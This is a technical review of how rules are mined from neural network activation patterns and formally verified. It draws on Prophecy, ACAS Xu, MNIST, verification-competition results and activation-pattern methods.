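| Layer | Patterns, clear of conflict | Largest support, clear of conflict | Largest support, weak left |
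|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 32,384 | 265 |
| 2 | 1,924 | 51,709 | 497 |
| 3 | 3,923 | 26,134 | 210 |
| 4 | 1,554 | 25,489 | 732 |
| 5 | 834 | 109,147 | 120 |

(The paper's text gives the largest support at layer 5 as 109,417, apparently the same figure with two digits swapped.)

For "clear of conflict", layer 3 has the most patterns, and the largest support at layer 4 is less than half of that at layer 2. The network therefore does not merge inputs steadily from layer to layer, which would make the number of patterns keep falling and the largest support keep rising. Only layer 5 clearly stands out for this postcondition. For "weak left", layer 5 has the lowest maximum support of any layer, so the best layer for one postcondition can be the worst for another.

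The largest supports are also far above average. At layer 1, the 2,937 patterns for "clear of conflict" covered 220,395 inputs, an average of 75 each, while the largest covered 32,384. The 1,031 patterns for "weak left" at the same layer covered about four inputs each. Many paths through these trees describe a handful of inputs, and only a few describe a broad regularity.

The right layer also depends on the purpose. Gopinath and colleagues tried using rules as shortcuts on the more accurate MNIST network. They ran the network up to a chosen layer and, if an input met a rule there, returned the rule's class and skipped the remaining layers. At an early layer with 4,608 neurons, using rules with a precision of at least 98 percent on a validation set cut the running time by 22 percent and lowered the network's overall accuracy from 99.43 to 99.03 percent. At a later layer, both the saving and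 the loss of accuracy were smaller, because the rules replaced less of the computation. Early layers therefore have an advantage for shortcuts that support does not measure.

### How stable the rules are

The rules also depend on the data and on the settings of the tree algorithm. *Decision Trees*, in the documentation for scikit-learn, the library that Prophecy uses, warns that small variations in the data might produce a completely different tree, as the sixth row did in the toy example. Each split determines which inputs reach the splits below it, so a change near the root can alter every path.

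When two neurons separate the labels about equally well, the choice between them can depend on a few inputs or the random seed. Prophecy lets the user fix the seed, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't show whether another seed would have given different rules.

The same documentation recommends limiting a tree's depth or setting a minimum number of inputs per leaf to prevent overfitting, in which the tree learns chance patterns in the training data. The published list of Prophecy's options includes neither limit. Users can ignore rules with low support after the tree is built, but the small groups of inputs will already have affected the tree's paths.

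*Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that when a decision tree imitates another model, our understanding of that model may depend more on the particular data used to grow the tree than on the model's structure. A proof removes part of this worry for layer properties, because a proved rule is true of the network however it was found. But a network may have many true rules, and the data can still determine which of them a user sees.

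The best available measurements come from the 2025 replication study by Formica and colleagues, who took the best pure rule for each label and averaged the results over all labels. Their labels describe what an image shows, not what the network predicts, although they removed misclassified images before growing the trees. They first compared network architectures. Then they split the data into seven parts for MNIST and five for lymphoma and, for each part, trained a network on the rest of the data. The table gives the lowest and highest averages.

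| What changed | Training recall | Held-out precision |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three architectures | 58.73–81.56% | 99.55–99.84% |
| MNIST, seven retrained networks | 72.99–84.96% | 99.32–99.55% |
| Lymphoma, two architectures | 48.24–81.75% | 99.37–99.64% |
| Lymphoma, five retrained networks | 65.91–89.56% | 97.45–99.73% |

Precision hardly changed on MNIST, but the share of images that the best rule covered changed a lot. Some individual labels also shifted more than the averages did. When Formica and colleagues retrained one MNIST architecture for a different version of the software, training recall rose from 51.51 to 69.78 percent for the group 0, 6, 8 and 9, and from 75.05 to 92.53 percent for the pair 2 and 7.

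In all of these comparisons, the network changed along with the tree, so some of the variation may reflect real differences between networks, which a good method should detect. A fairer test of the trees would hold the network fixed. The two studies by Formica and colleagues allow a rough version of this test because they used the same downloaded networks. The 2025 study removed misclassified images before growing the trees, while the 2026 study kept them.

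On MNIST this made little difference for single digits. The largest change was for digit 8, where the best rule's training recall fell from 59.08 to 53.89 percent. But on one lymphoma network, the best rule's recall for a label that combined two of the three types rose from 28.93 to 53.33 percent, while precision stayed above 99.9 percent. The studies were not designed to make this comparison, and other settings may also have differed, but the result suggests that a modest change in procedure can nearly double the best rule's recall on the same network.

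Recall and precision also don't measure whether two runs produce the same rules, because two rules can have the same recall but use different neurons or cover different images. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) discusses measures that would detect these differences. One is the share of inputs that two trees assign to the same class. Another is a distance based on the best matching between the paths of the two trees, which suits layer properties well because each path is a candidate rule. Neither Formica and colleagues nor Gopinath and colleagues report such a comparison, so it is unclear how often two runs on the same network would produce the same rules.

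## Proving that every input in a group gets the same output

A decision tree yields candidate rules that have no exceptions in the data. To prove that a candidate is a layer property, a verifier must also rule out exceptions among all other inputs. For a pattern s and a postcondition P, it searches for an input that satisfies s but whose output violates P.

### Proof, counterexample or timeout

If no such input exists, the constraints are unsatisfiable ("unsat"), and s is a layer property for P. If the verifier finds one ("sat"), that input is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on it. The verifier may also run out of time, which leaves the rule neither proved nor refuted.

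For a postcondition such as "the predicted class is 2", the 2025 version of Prophecy runs a separate query for each of the nine other digits. For 7, it checks whether the network scores 7 higher than 2 on any input that meets the rule. A verifier can therefore prove part of a rule by excluding some of the other digits, even if it runs out of time on the rest.

A proof establishes only the exact statement that the verifier checked. In the toy network, the postcondition for class 1 is y1 > y2, so any input with y2 ≥ y1 is an exception. But with the queries that Gopinath and colleagues describe in 2025, the verifier searches only for inputs that give a rival class a strictly higher score. It would therefore accept the false rule "b off" for class 1, because the rule's only exceptions, such as (−1, 0), are ties. Exact ties are rare in trained networks, so this seldom matters.

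Counterexamples can be useful in themselves. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used Reluplex to check rules for the smaller MNIST network, and some checks returned images that met a rule but got the wrong class. These images were close to dataset images with the same pattern, so Gopinath and colleagues regard them as potential adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that alter the network's answer.

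### Why the search is hard

Within one complete on/off pattern, the network is linear, and a linear programming solver can quickly check for a counterexample. But the number of patterns can double with each neuron that could be either on or off, which makes it difficult to check them all.

Verifiers avoid much of this work. Reluplex and its successor, Marabou, first look for values that satisfy the linear constraints, and split a ReLU into its two cases only when they have to. Another method, branch and bound, first calculates limits on each neuron's total across the region. If the total can only be positive or only negative, the neuron needs no splitting. Otherwise the algorithm may split the neuron into two cases and recalculate the limits for each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the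 best tools in this annual contest have converged on branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

The amount of splitting depends on the region. A typical verification problem concerns a small box, such as all images that differ from one photograph by at most 1/255 in each pixel, and many neurons cannot change state inside it. A layer property has no such box, so almost any neuron before the named layer could be on or off. One generator of contest problems makes them harder in the same way, by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that could be on or off.

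In the worst case, verification is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of short logical clauses. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time. A benchmark in the 2025 contest turns each 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each input is a number from 0 to 1 representing one logical variable. One output reaches 1 if the values satisfy the formula, and another rises above 0 if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is therefore a solution to the formula, so a verifier that could answer all such queries quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

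The benchmark had 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, and three of the seven tools got all 100 right. One tool, PyRAT, found all 50 solutions but proved only 9 of the other 50 formulas unsolvable, so showing that no exception exists can be much harder than finding one. SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of reasoning about all of them, found 10 solutions and received penalties for 33 incorrect answers. Testing a rule on held-out data is also sampling, so it can miss exceptions too.

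### Tightening a rule after a counterexample

A counterexample refutes a rule as it stands, but a stricter version may still be true. The 2019 paper tightens rules as follows:

1. Find every neuron in the layer that has the same on/off state for all dataset inputs that meet the rule. Add these states to the pattern and run the verifier again.
2. If this fails, take one input that meets the rule and fix every neuron in the layer to its state for that input. Run the verifier again.
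3. If this also fails, discard the rule.

In the toy network, step 1 turns the false rule "b off" into a true layer property. Two of the five inputs in the earlier example, (0, −1) and (1, −1), meet the false rule. Both turn a on, so step 1 changes the rule to "a on, b off". The counterexample (−1, 0) no longer meets the rule because it leaves a off, and the support is still two.

Step 1 never reduces the support in the dataset, because it adds only states that all the supporting inputs share. It can exclude inputs outside the dataset. Step 2 can greatly reduce the support, since the chosen input may share its full layer pattern with few others.

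Gopinath and colleagues also considered adding each counterexample to the dataset and growing a new tree. The new rules would avoid that counterexample but might have others, and each attempt would need more calls to the verifier.

Extra conditions can also make a true rule easier to prove. A network's output depends on the input only through the activations at the named layer, so a verifier can skip the earlier layers and check all activations that meet the rule's conditions, whether or not any input produces them. If none violates the postcondition, the rule holds for every input.

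This shortcut fails for the toy rule "c on", although the rule is true. Without the earlier layers, the verifier can't rule out c = 1 and d = 2, values that no input produces but that would give class 2 the higher score. Adding the redundant condition "d off" leaves the group of inputs unchanged, but the scores are now c and −c, and the proof is immediate. A minimal pattern is therefore not always the easiest to prove.

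### What the 2025 tool checks

Reluplex could not handle the convolutional layers of the more accurate MNIST network, so the 2019 proofs covered only simpler networks. The 2025 version of Prophecy uses Marabou, and Gopinath and colleagues ran it on a network with convolutional layers.

The tool also has a different way of dealing with rules that it cannot prove. For a given label, it selects the rule with the highest support and goes through up to three rounds:

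1. Collect the training inputs that meet the rule. Record the lowest and highest value of each pixel among them, and of each neuron in the rule's layer. Search for counterexamples only among inputs whose pixels and layer values all stay within these ranges.
2. If any rival classes remain, fix the layer values to those of one supporting input. Leave the pixels free within their ranges, and query the remaining rivals again.
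3. If any rivals still remain, fix the pixels to those of that input as well.

With ten classes, this takes at most 27 queries. Round 3 always succeeds because it covers only one input, which is already known to have the right output. So the procedure always ends with a successful check, even if the original rule is false.

Round 2 adds almost as little, because two inputs with identical values at a layer of a feed-forward network get identical outputs. Fixing the layer values to those of a supporting input therefore guarantees the right output, and Round 2 can fail only because of a timeout or a rounding problem.

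Only round 1 can provide much new information, and it covers only part of the rule. The ranges form a box around the supporting data. Every supporting input meets the rule, so the box of layer values lies inside the region the rule allows. But that region may extend well beyond the box. The rule usually leaves some neurons free, whereas the box limits all of them, and if the rule only requires a neuron to be above zero, the box also sets a maximum. The paper describes round 1 as an attempt to prove the rule on its entire region, which overstates what the query covers.

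In the toy network, round 1 succeeds even for the false rule "b off". The rule's supporting inputs are (0, −1) and (1, −1), so its box is the line segment between them. Every input on that segment gets class 1, and the exception (−1, 0) lies outside the box. The threshold rule "a on, b on, b at most 4" had only one supporting input, (1, 0), so its box is a single point. Round 1 would again succeed, although (2, 1.5) meets this rule and gets class 2.

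With thousands of supporting images, the box can be large and contain many untested images. But the verifier proves the rule only for inputs in the box, whereas a layer property must hold for all inputs. Prophecy can count how many training and validation inputs fall inside a proved region. This count would help users judge how much of a rule the proof covers, but the paper does not report it for its MNIST examples.

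For networks that estimate a number, the tool may also need a different postcondition. In the aircraft wing example, the rule was about whether the noise estimate was within 0.192 of the correct value, which is unknown for new inputs. Gopinath and colleagues instead checked whether the estimate stayed between the lowest and highest estimates for the supporting inputs, with a margin of 0.192 on each side. This rules out extreme outputs, but an estimate within that range can still be wrong.

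### Two rules for handwritten digits

The paper applies this procedure to two of the MNIST rules discussed earlier. The rule for digit 5 passed round 1 in 15 seconds. Most of this proof is simple arithmetic, because the rule's own limits on the class scores already exclude every rival except 9. Marabou excluded 9 within the box. (The formula printed for this result has its inequality the wrong way round, but the paper's description of the query makes the meaning clear.)

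The rule for digit 2 is more informative because it concerns a hidden layer of 32 neurons. In round 1, Marabou excluded the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes. Rounds 2 and 3 could not provide useful information about 0, 1 and 3, for the reasons given above. The proof therefore rules out only six of the nine other digits, and it applies only to inputs in a box around 917 training images.

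Only one set of weights separates the 32 neurons from the scores, so the difficulty probably comes from the earlier layers. Some combinations of the 32 values may favour 0, 1 or 3, and the verifier has to reason through two convolutional layers and a pooling layer to determine whether any image in the box can produce them.

The held-out results are another reason for caution. About 5 percent of the held-out images that met the rule for 2 were either other digits or images of a 2 that the network misclassified. Some may have been other digits that the network classified as a 2, which would not contradict a rule about the predicted class. But if the network assigned any of them to another class, the full rule is false, even if Marabou proves that it holds inside the box.

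### Splitting a proof at a layer

So far, the aim has been to prove the rule itself. A layer property can also help to prove a contract that someone wrote by hand, of the form "if A holds for the input, B holds for the output". Gopinath and colleagues split such a proof into two parts:

- A implies s, so every input in the region A meets the pattern s.
- s implies B, so every input that meets the pattern has the required output.

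Together, these show that A implies B. Logicians call an intermediate statement like s an interpolant. In the toy network, let A be the square where x1 is between 1 and 2 and x2 is between −2 and −1, and let B be "the predicted class is 1". Every input in the square turns c on, and the network predicts class 1 whenever c is on, so the contract holds.

The proof that A implies s needs only the part of the network up to the chosen layer. The proof that s implies B does not depend on A, so engineers can reuse it for other contracts with the same B. If they want to show that the network advises "clear of conflict" in five different situations, they may need to prove that s implies B only once.

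A suitable s is hard to find because it must include every input in A and still guarantee B. Tightening the pattern makes it easier to prove that s implies B, but may exclude some inputs in A.

### Three ACAS Xu proofs

Gopinath and colleagues tested this idea on three contracts for network 1_1 of ACAS Xu. In each, the required advisory was "clear of conflict":

- **Property 1:** the intruder is between 36,000 and 60,760 feet away and heading in nearly the opposite direction, and both aircraft are fast.
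- **Property 2:** the intruder is between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away and heading in almost exactly the opposite direction, with a wide range of possible speeds.
- **Property 3:** the intruder is more than about 55,900 feet away and slow, while the unmanned aircraft is fast.

The best candidate for all three was the same pattern at layer 5, which 109,417 inputs in the full dataset met. The table shows how many dataset inputs in each region met it and how long the proofs took with Reluplex.

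| Property | Inputs in the region that met the pattern | Direct proof | Using the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | Timed out after 12 hours | Longest parallel job: 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 256 of 441 | 5 hours | Longest parallel job: 1 hour 30 minutes |

Gopinath and colleagues used the two-part method only for property 1. The original pattern was not strict enough to prove the advisory "clear of conflict", so they tightened it to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Reluplex then took 5 minutes to prove that the tightened pattern implied the advisory, and 2 minutes to prove that every input in the region matched the pattern. These times exclude learning the pattern.

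The paper does not report how many inputs met the tightened pattern, so it is unclear whether the proved pattern still described a large group. All 195 dataset inputs in the region of property 1 must have met it, because Reluplex proved this for the whole region. The support could still have been as high as 109,417 if all supporting inputs shared the added states. Only two neurons remained free, so 28 percent of the dataset would then have produced at most four different on/off patterns at this layer. The paper mentions two refinement steps, which suggests that adding only shared states was not enough, but fixing the whole layer would have constrained 50 neurons, and the proved pattern constrained 48.

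Even so, proving the layer property took much less time than proving the input properties separately. The layer property took 5 minutes, while the 3,600 input properties from the original pattern took an average of 1 minute each, or 60 hours of verifier time in total.

For properties 2 and 3, the pattern covered only 69 and 58 percent of the dataset inputs in the region, so it could not serve as the intermediate statement. Gopinath and colleagues instead used it to divide the work. They recorded the complete on/off pattern up to layer 5 for each supporting input in the region, and a separate job for each complete pattern checked that the network gave the right advisory. These checks took an hour for property 2 and under 6 minutes for property 3. To cover the rest of the region, the researchers drew boxes inside the parts these complete patterns described and ran further parallel jobs on everything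 outside the boxes.

The times for properties 2 and 3 are therefore hard to compare with the time for a direct proof. The paper gives the duration of the longest job, but not the number of jobs or their total running time. Splitting a large problem into parallel jobs can shorten the wait even without a layer property. The *Marabou Tutorial* slides list a general "Split and Conquer" option that does this with as many workers as the user chooses. A fair test would compare the two ways of splitting on the same number of processors, but Gopinath and colleagues did not run one.

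Direct verification has also become much faster. The 2025 contest used ten ACAS Xu properties from the original Reluplex study, which Gopinath and colleagues also drew on. The contest tested four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, making 186 problems with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools solved all 186, one without a graphics processor. For networks of this size, splitting a proof at a layer probably no longer saves much time.

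### The present reach of verifiers

The next table gives an idea of how verifiers perform on other networks, using the 2025 contest results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. "Inputs" means the number of values that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
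| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generation | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved every problem for image generators with up to 68 million parameters, where only five inputs could vary, each within a small range. It failed on more than a third of the CIFAR-100 problems, although those networks were much smaller than the largest generators. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, had left out problems that a basic version of its method could solve, and the tool had 100 seconds to solve each problem.

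Most of these problems concern a small region around one input, so they are a poor guide to how easily a verifier could prove a layer property. The controller benchmark is a better guide, because its statements must hold across a controller's entire range of possible states. The winning tool solved all of the benchmark's 12 problems, but the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs. PyRAT, which finished third overall, solved eight.

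The contest's more modern networks were small. Its vision transformers had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the VGG-16 problems allowed only one pixel to change.

One way to deal with a large model is to verify only its final part, as the sentence-classification benchmark does. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the embedding. For each sentence, the researchers generated variations with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing all their embeddings. The verifier then checked whether the network assigned the right class to every point in the box.

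This is like proving that s implies B without proving that A implies s. If the check succeeds, any variation whose embedding falls inside the box gets the right class, but a new variation may fall outside it. As with Prophecy's boxes, the data limit how far the proof extends.

Another benchmark avoids meaningless inputs, such as images of static, by placing an image generator in front of an MNIST classifier. The verifier checks only images that the generator can produce by slanting a given digit within set limits. Three tools solved all 72 problems, proving 65 and finding counterexamples to the other 7. The proofs don't cover slanted digits that the generator cannot produce.

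Researchers are also still working on splitting proofs. Kaulen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on "assume-guarantee reasoning" for neural networks by the team behind NeuralSAT, the contest's second-placed tool. In this approach, one part of a system is proved to meet a condition, and the proof about the next part can then assume that condition, just as s connects the two halves of an ACAS Xu proof.

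Verifiers can be wrong. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported that 190 of the 200 statements held, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers conflict with those counterexamples. NNV can use a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. Rounding can also make the same counterexample violate a statement on one computer and satisfy it on another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the number of answers they marked as incorrect or unsupported rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

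Users can easily check a counterexample by running the network, but a bare report of "unsat" is not easy to check, so Marabou has an option to produce a proof that a separate program can check. According to the *Marabou Tutorial*, this option does not work with Split and Conquer, so users must choose between a checkable proof and the parallel search that large problems may need.

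## Other groupings: patterns common to a class, and clusters

A decision tree usually produces many candidate rules for a class, each covering some of its inputs. Geng, Le and colleagues (*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, 2023) instead looked for a single activation pattern that most inputs of a class share, which they called a neural activation pattern (NAP). A NAP can fix neurons in all of a network's hidden layers, whereas a layer property fixes neurons in only one layer.

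Geng and colleagues wanted a better property for verifiers to prove. Verifiers usually prove that a network gives the same class to every image in a small box around a known image. In one example, a test image of a 1 differs from the closest training image by as much as 0.5294 in a single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But changing the training image's pixels by at most 0.2 is enough to make the network predict an 8. A box around the training image large enough to include the test image would therefore also include misclassified images, so no verifier could prove that the network gives the whole box one class.

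### Mining a pattern by counting

The method needs the training inputs of one class and a threshold δ above 0.5. For each hidden neuron, it counts the share of these inputs that turn the neuron on:

- If the share is at least δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be on.
- If the share is at most 1 − δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be off.
- Otherwise the neuron is free.

In the toy network, three of the five example inputs get class 1: (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). All three turn a and c on and leave d off, while b varies. With δ = 1, the NAP for class 1 is therefore "a on, c on, d off". Because this NAP also uses the second layer, it can separate (1, 0) from (4, 3), which no on/off rule for the first layer could do.

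The counting method uses only inputs from one class, unlike a decision tree, so it also fixes neurons that are on for almost every digit and do little to tell a 1 from a 7. In an earlier version of *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that at δ = 0.99, each digit's pattern shared at least 83 percent of its neurons with the pattern of some other digit, though the two patterns may require opposite states for some of these neurons.

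### What the threshold controls

The threshold applies to each neuron separately, so with δ = 0.99, fewer than 99 percent of inputs may follow the whole pattern. In a six-neuron network from the 2023 paper, ten training points belong to class 1. Eight of these points turn the first neuron on, nine leave the sixth off, and all ten agree on the other four neurons. With δ = 0.8, the pattern fixes all six neurons, but only seven of the ten points follow all of it, because the two exceptions for the first neuron and the one for the sixth are different points.

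With hundreds of neurons, the exceptions add up quickly. The table shows how many MNIST test images follow the patterns at four thresholds. The last two columns give totals for all ten digits.

| δ | Images of 0 that follow the pattern for 0 (of 980) | Other digits that follow it | Images that follow their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
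| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

A lower δ makes the pattern stricter, because more neurons reach the threshold, although Geng and colleagues describe it as "relaxing" the pattern. Even lowering δ from 1.00 to 0.99 reduces the share of zeros that follow the pattern from 98.7 to 79.1 percent.

The fall could have been much larger. On one MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, the pattern for 0 at δ = 0.99 fixes 751 neurons. If each of these neurons independently had exceptions in 1 percent of images, only about 0.05 percent of images would follow the whole pattern. Presumably the fall was smaller because many neurons have fewer exceptions than the threshold allows, and because the same unusual images are exceptions for many neurons.

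The paper's formal definition requires a share δ of the class to follow the whole pattern, but its counting method does not ensure this. A footnote describes the method as approximate.

NAPs cover more of a class than tree rules do, but they are much longer. At δ = 0.99, the NAPs have an average recall of 78 percent and hundreds of conditions, while the best single rules of Formica and colleagues have about 60 percent recall and 20 conditions. The comparison is rough because the networks differ.

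### A proved pattern for the digit 1

Like a tree rule, a mined NAP still needs a proof. Geng and colleagues used Marabou to test the patterns for the digit 1, first on images within 0.2 of the training image described above. Without any pattern, Marabou found images that the network classifies as 0, 2 or 8, and it timed out on the other six digits. When the images also had to follow the pattern for δ = 1.00, Marabou ruled out two of the nine digits but found counterexamples for four. With the pattern for δ = 0.99, it ruled out all nine.

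It still excluded all nine after the researchers dropped the limit on distance. The network therefore classifies every possible image that follows this pattern as a 1, including images of static. The pattern appears in 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84 percent) and in no test image of another digit.

Geng and colleagues call the pattern "a reasonable machine-checkable definition of digit 1". It is a sufficient condition but not a full definition, since 176 test images of a 1 do not follow it. It also applies only to this network.

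Geng and colleagues combine a pattern with a box around an image when the pattern alone is not enough. They took seven MNIST problems from the 2021 verification contest in which the box was known to contain a misclassified image. With patterns for δ = 0.99 and pixel changes of up to 0.05, Marabou proved for all seven problems that the network correctly classifies every image in the box that follows the pattern. With pixel changes of up to 0.3, it proved this for six. In the seventh, where the original image is a 9, it found an image that follows the pattern for 9 but that the network classifies as a 4. These proofs do not make the network more robust, since the misclassified images are still in the boxes and the proofs leave them out because they do not follow the pattern.

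### Weaker results on photographs

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Geng and colleagues used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons. No pattern exists at δ = 1.00, so they used three lower thresholds. They again chose seven images for which the contest had found misclassified images nearby. The table shows how many of the seven cases Marabou proved, refuted with a counterexample, or left undecided.

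| Largest pixel change | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 proved, 2 refuted, 1 undecided | 5 proved, 2 refuted | 6 proved, 1 refuted |
| 0.024 | 2 proved, 5 refuted | 2 proved, 3 refuted, 2 undecided | 5 proved, 2 refuted |
| 0.12 | 6 refuted, 1 undecided | 2 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 4 refuted |

One image failed at all nine settings. A "proved" case rules out only one of the nine rival classes, the next in the dataset's numbering, because the contest used the same test. These proofs also apply only inside a box, unlike the proof for the digit 1.

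The best results come from δ = 0.90, where the patterns are strictest. On MNIST, fewer than 8 percent of test images followed their digit's pattern at this threshold. The CIFAR-10 results don't include these counts, so the patterns behind these proofs may cover very few photographs.

### Keeping the patterns of two classes apart

For patterns to certify predictions, no input should follow the patterns of two classes at once. Geng and colleagues call this non-ambiguity. It holds automatically if one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off. In the toy network, the NAP for class 1 requires c to be on. The two example inputs with class 2 give the NAP "b on, c off, d on", so no input can follow both. If two patterns do not conflict on any neuron, a verifier has to search for an input that follows both.

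At δ = 1.00, the researchers could construct, for any pair of digits, an input that follows both digits' patterns. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no pair has such an input. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the digit 1. Patterns that each guarantee a different class cannot share an input, but two patterns with no shared input may still both include misclassified images.

Some test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their label. One example in the 2022 version by Geng and colleagues is an image labelled 7 that follows the pattern for 2 and that the network classifies as a 2. They argue that in many of these cases a person would agree with the network's classification, and the label is wrong.

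### Removing unnecessary neurons

The counting method fixes many neurons that a proof may not need, so in their 2024 paper on minimal patterns, Geng and colleagues developed three ways to shorten NAPs.

**Coarsen** starts with a mined pattern that the verifier has proved. Like the last stage of iterative relaxation, it then tries to free one neuron at a time, and keeps a neuron only if the verifier can't prove the pattern without it. In the toy pattern "a on, c on, d off", it can free a and d but not c, which leaves "c on". One pass is enough, because freeing more neurons only adds inputs, so a neuron that was necessary earlier remains necessary. The verifier had five minutes per call, and Coarsen kept the neuron if the call timed out, so some published patterns may still contain unnecessary neurons.

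**StochCoarsen** saves time by freeing a random selection of neurons at once. If the proof succeeds, those neurons stay free and the method draws again from the rest. If the proof fails, it tries another selection. To find a pattern with s neurons, the method keeps each fixed neuron fixed with probability e^(−1/s) in each draw. The chance of keeping all s necessary neurons is then 1/e, or about 37 percent, for any s.

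**OptAdvPrune** uses adversarial examples to guess which neurons matter. It attacks the training inputs of a class and records every neuron whose state in an adversarial example contradicts the pattern, since that neuron may be what keeps the example out of the group. It leaves all other neurons unconstrained and runs the verifier only at the end. The guess depends on which adversarial examples the attacks find. For one class of a breast cancer classifier, it picked 43 neurons, including only 25 of the 31 that Coarsen had kept.

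The next table compares the methods on the MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons. "Coverage" is the share of the digit's test images that follow the pattern.

| Method | Neurons fixed, digit 0 | Verifier calls | Coverage | Neurons fixed, digit 1 | Verifier calls | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.51% | 745 | 1 | 70.11% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.78% | 491 | 745 | 98.59% |
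| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.01% | 559 | 27 | 93.68% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.32% | 630 | 18 | 85.51% |

Coarsen's patterns cover about as many images as the δ = 1.00 patterns of 2023, but Coarsen's have passed verification. StochCoarsen's coverage is about five points lower than Coarsen's, but it needs less than 5 percent as many calls. Even the shortest patterns fix almost 500 neurons, far too many for a person to read as an explanation.

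Two details make these results harder to interpret. The 2024 paper counts a pattern as proved whether it guarantees the class for all inputs or only for those inside a box, and the MNIST table does not show which applies. The counting method's coverage is also lower than in 2023, when 84 percent of the test images of a 1 followed the pattern at the same threshold.

The paper estimates that Coarsen enlarged the region for digit 0 by a factor of 10^8. The change in coverage is more informative than this factor, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and widening a box by only 2.4 percent along each of them multiplies its volume by about as much.

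ACAS Xu has few enough input variables to compare regions directly. Boxes around three reference inputs covered 4.23 percent of the "weak left" region mentioned earlier, and a single pattern learned from the same three inputs covered 10.61 percent. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36 percent, or 32.43 percent after shortening. Even the shortened pattern left out about two thirds of the region, whose irregular shape is hard to capture with one pattern.

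Geng and colleagues also applied OptAdvPrune to VGG-19, an image classifier whose fully connected layers have 8,192 neurons. The network was too large for a proof, so they attacked it instead. They chose images that the network classified correctly and that followed their class's pattern, and generated 100 adversarial examples from each image. None of these followed the pattern. But the patterns covered only about 40 percent of the training images of their class, so most ordinary images do not follow them either. The attacks also aimed only to change the predicted class, whereas an attacker who knew the pattern could search for misclassified images that follow it.

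### Clusters of activation vectors

Layer properties and NAPs are conditions on neurons, whereas a cluster is a set of inputs whose activation vectors (the lists of all activations at a layer) are close together. Clustering needs no labels or postcondition, so it can reveal groups that nobody thought to look for, but it guarantees nothing about the output.

The toy network shows how the two kinds of group differ. The inputs (1, −1) and (100, −100) turn the same neurons on, but their first-layer activations are (2, 0) and (200, 0), so a clustering algorithm would probably separate them. The inputs (1.7, 0.7) and (1.8, 0.8) have the activations (1, 2.4) and (1, 2.6), so it would probably group them together, even though the network assigns the first to class 1 and the class scores are tied for the second.

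Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, also use the term "neural activation pattern", but they mean a cluster of this kind. (*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* cites their paper but uses the term for on/off patterns. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025), NAP stands for "neuron activation profile", the average activations of a group that the researcher has chosen in advance, minus the expected average.)

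Their method has four steps:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record the activations at one layer.
2. In a convolutional layer, where each unit produces a grid of values for different parts of the image, summarise each grid, for example by its average. An animal at the top of a picture then counts the same as one at the bottom.
3. Divide each unit's values by its largest absolute value, so that units with a wide range do not dominate.
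4. Group the results with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without needing to know how many there are. It leaves inputs in sparse areas unclustered.

In a small network trained on MNIST, the first layer already separated upright 1s from those leaning left or right. In a late layer of ResNet-50 V2, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, one cluster consisted of images of people holding fish. Bäuerle and colleagues checked the training images of the tench, a freshwater fish, and found almost all showed someone holding the fish. The network may therefore have learned to recognise the person or the pose as much as the fish. This would not have been apparent from a postcondition such as "the predicted class is tench" alone.

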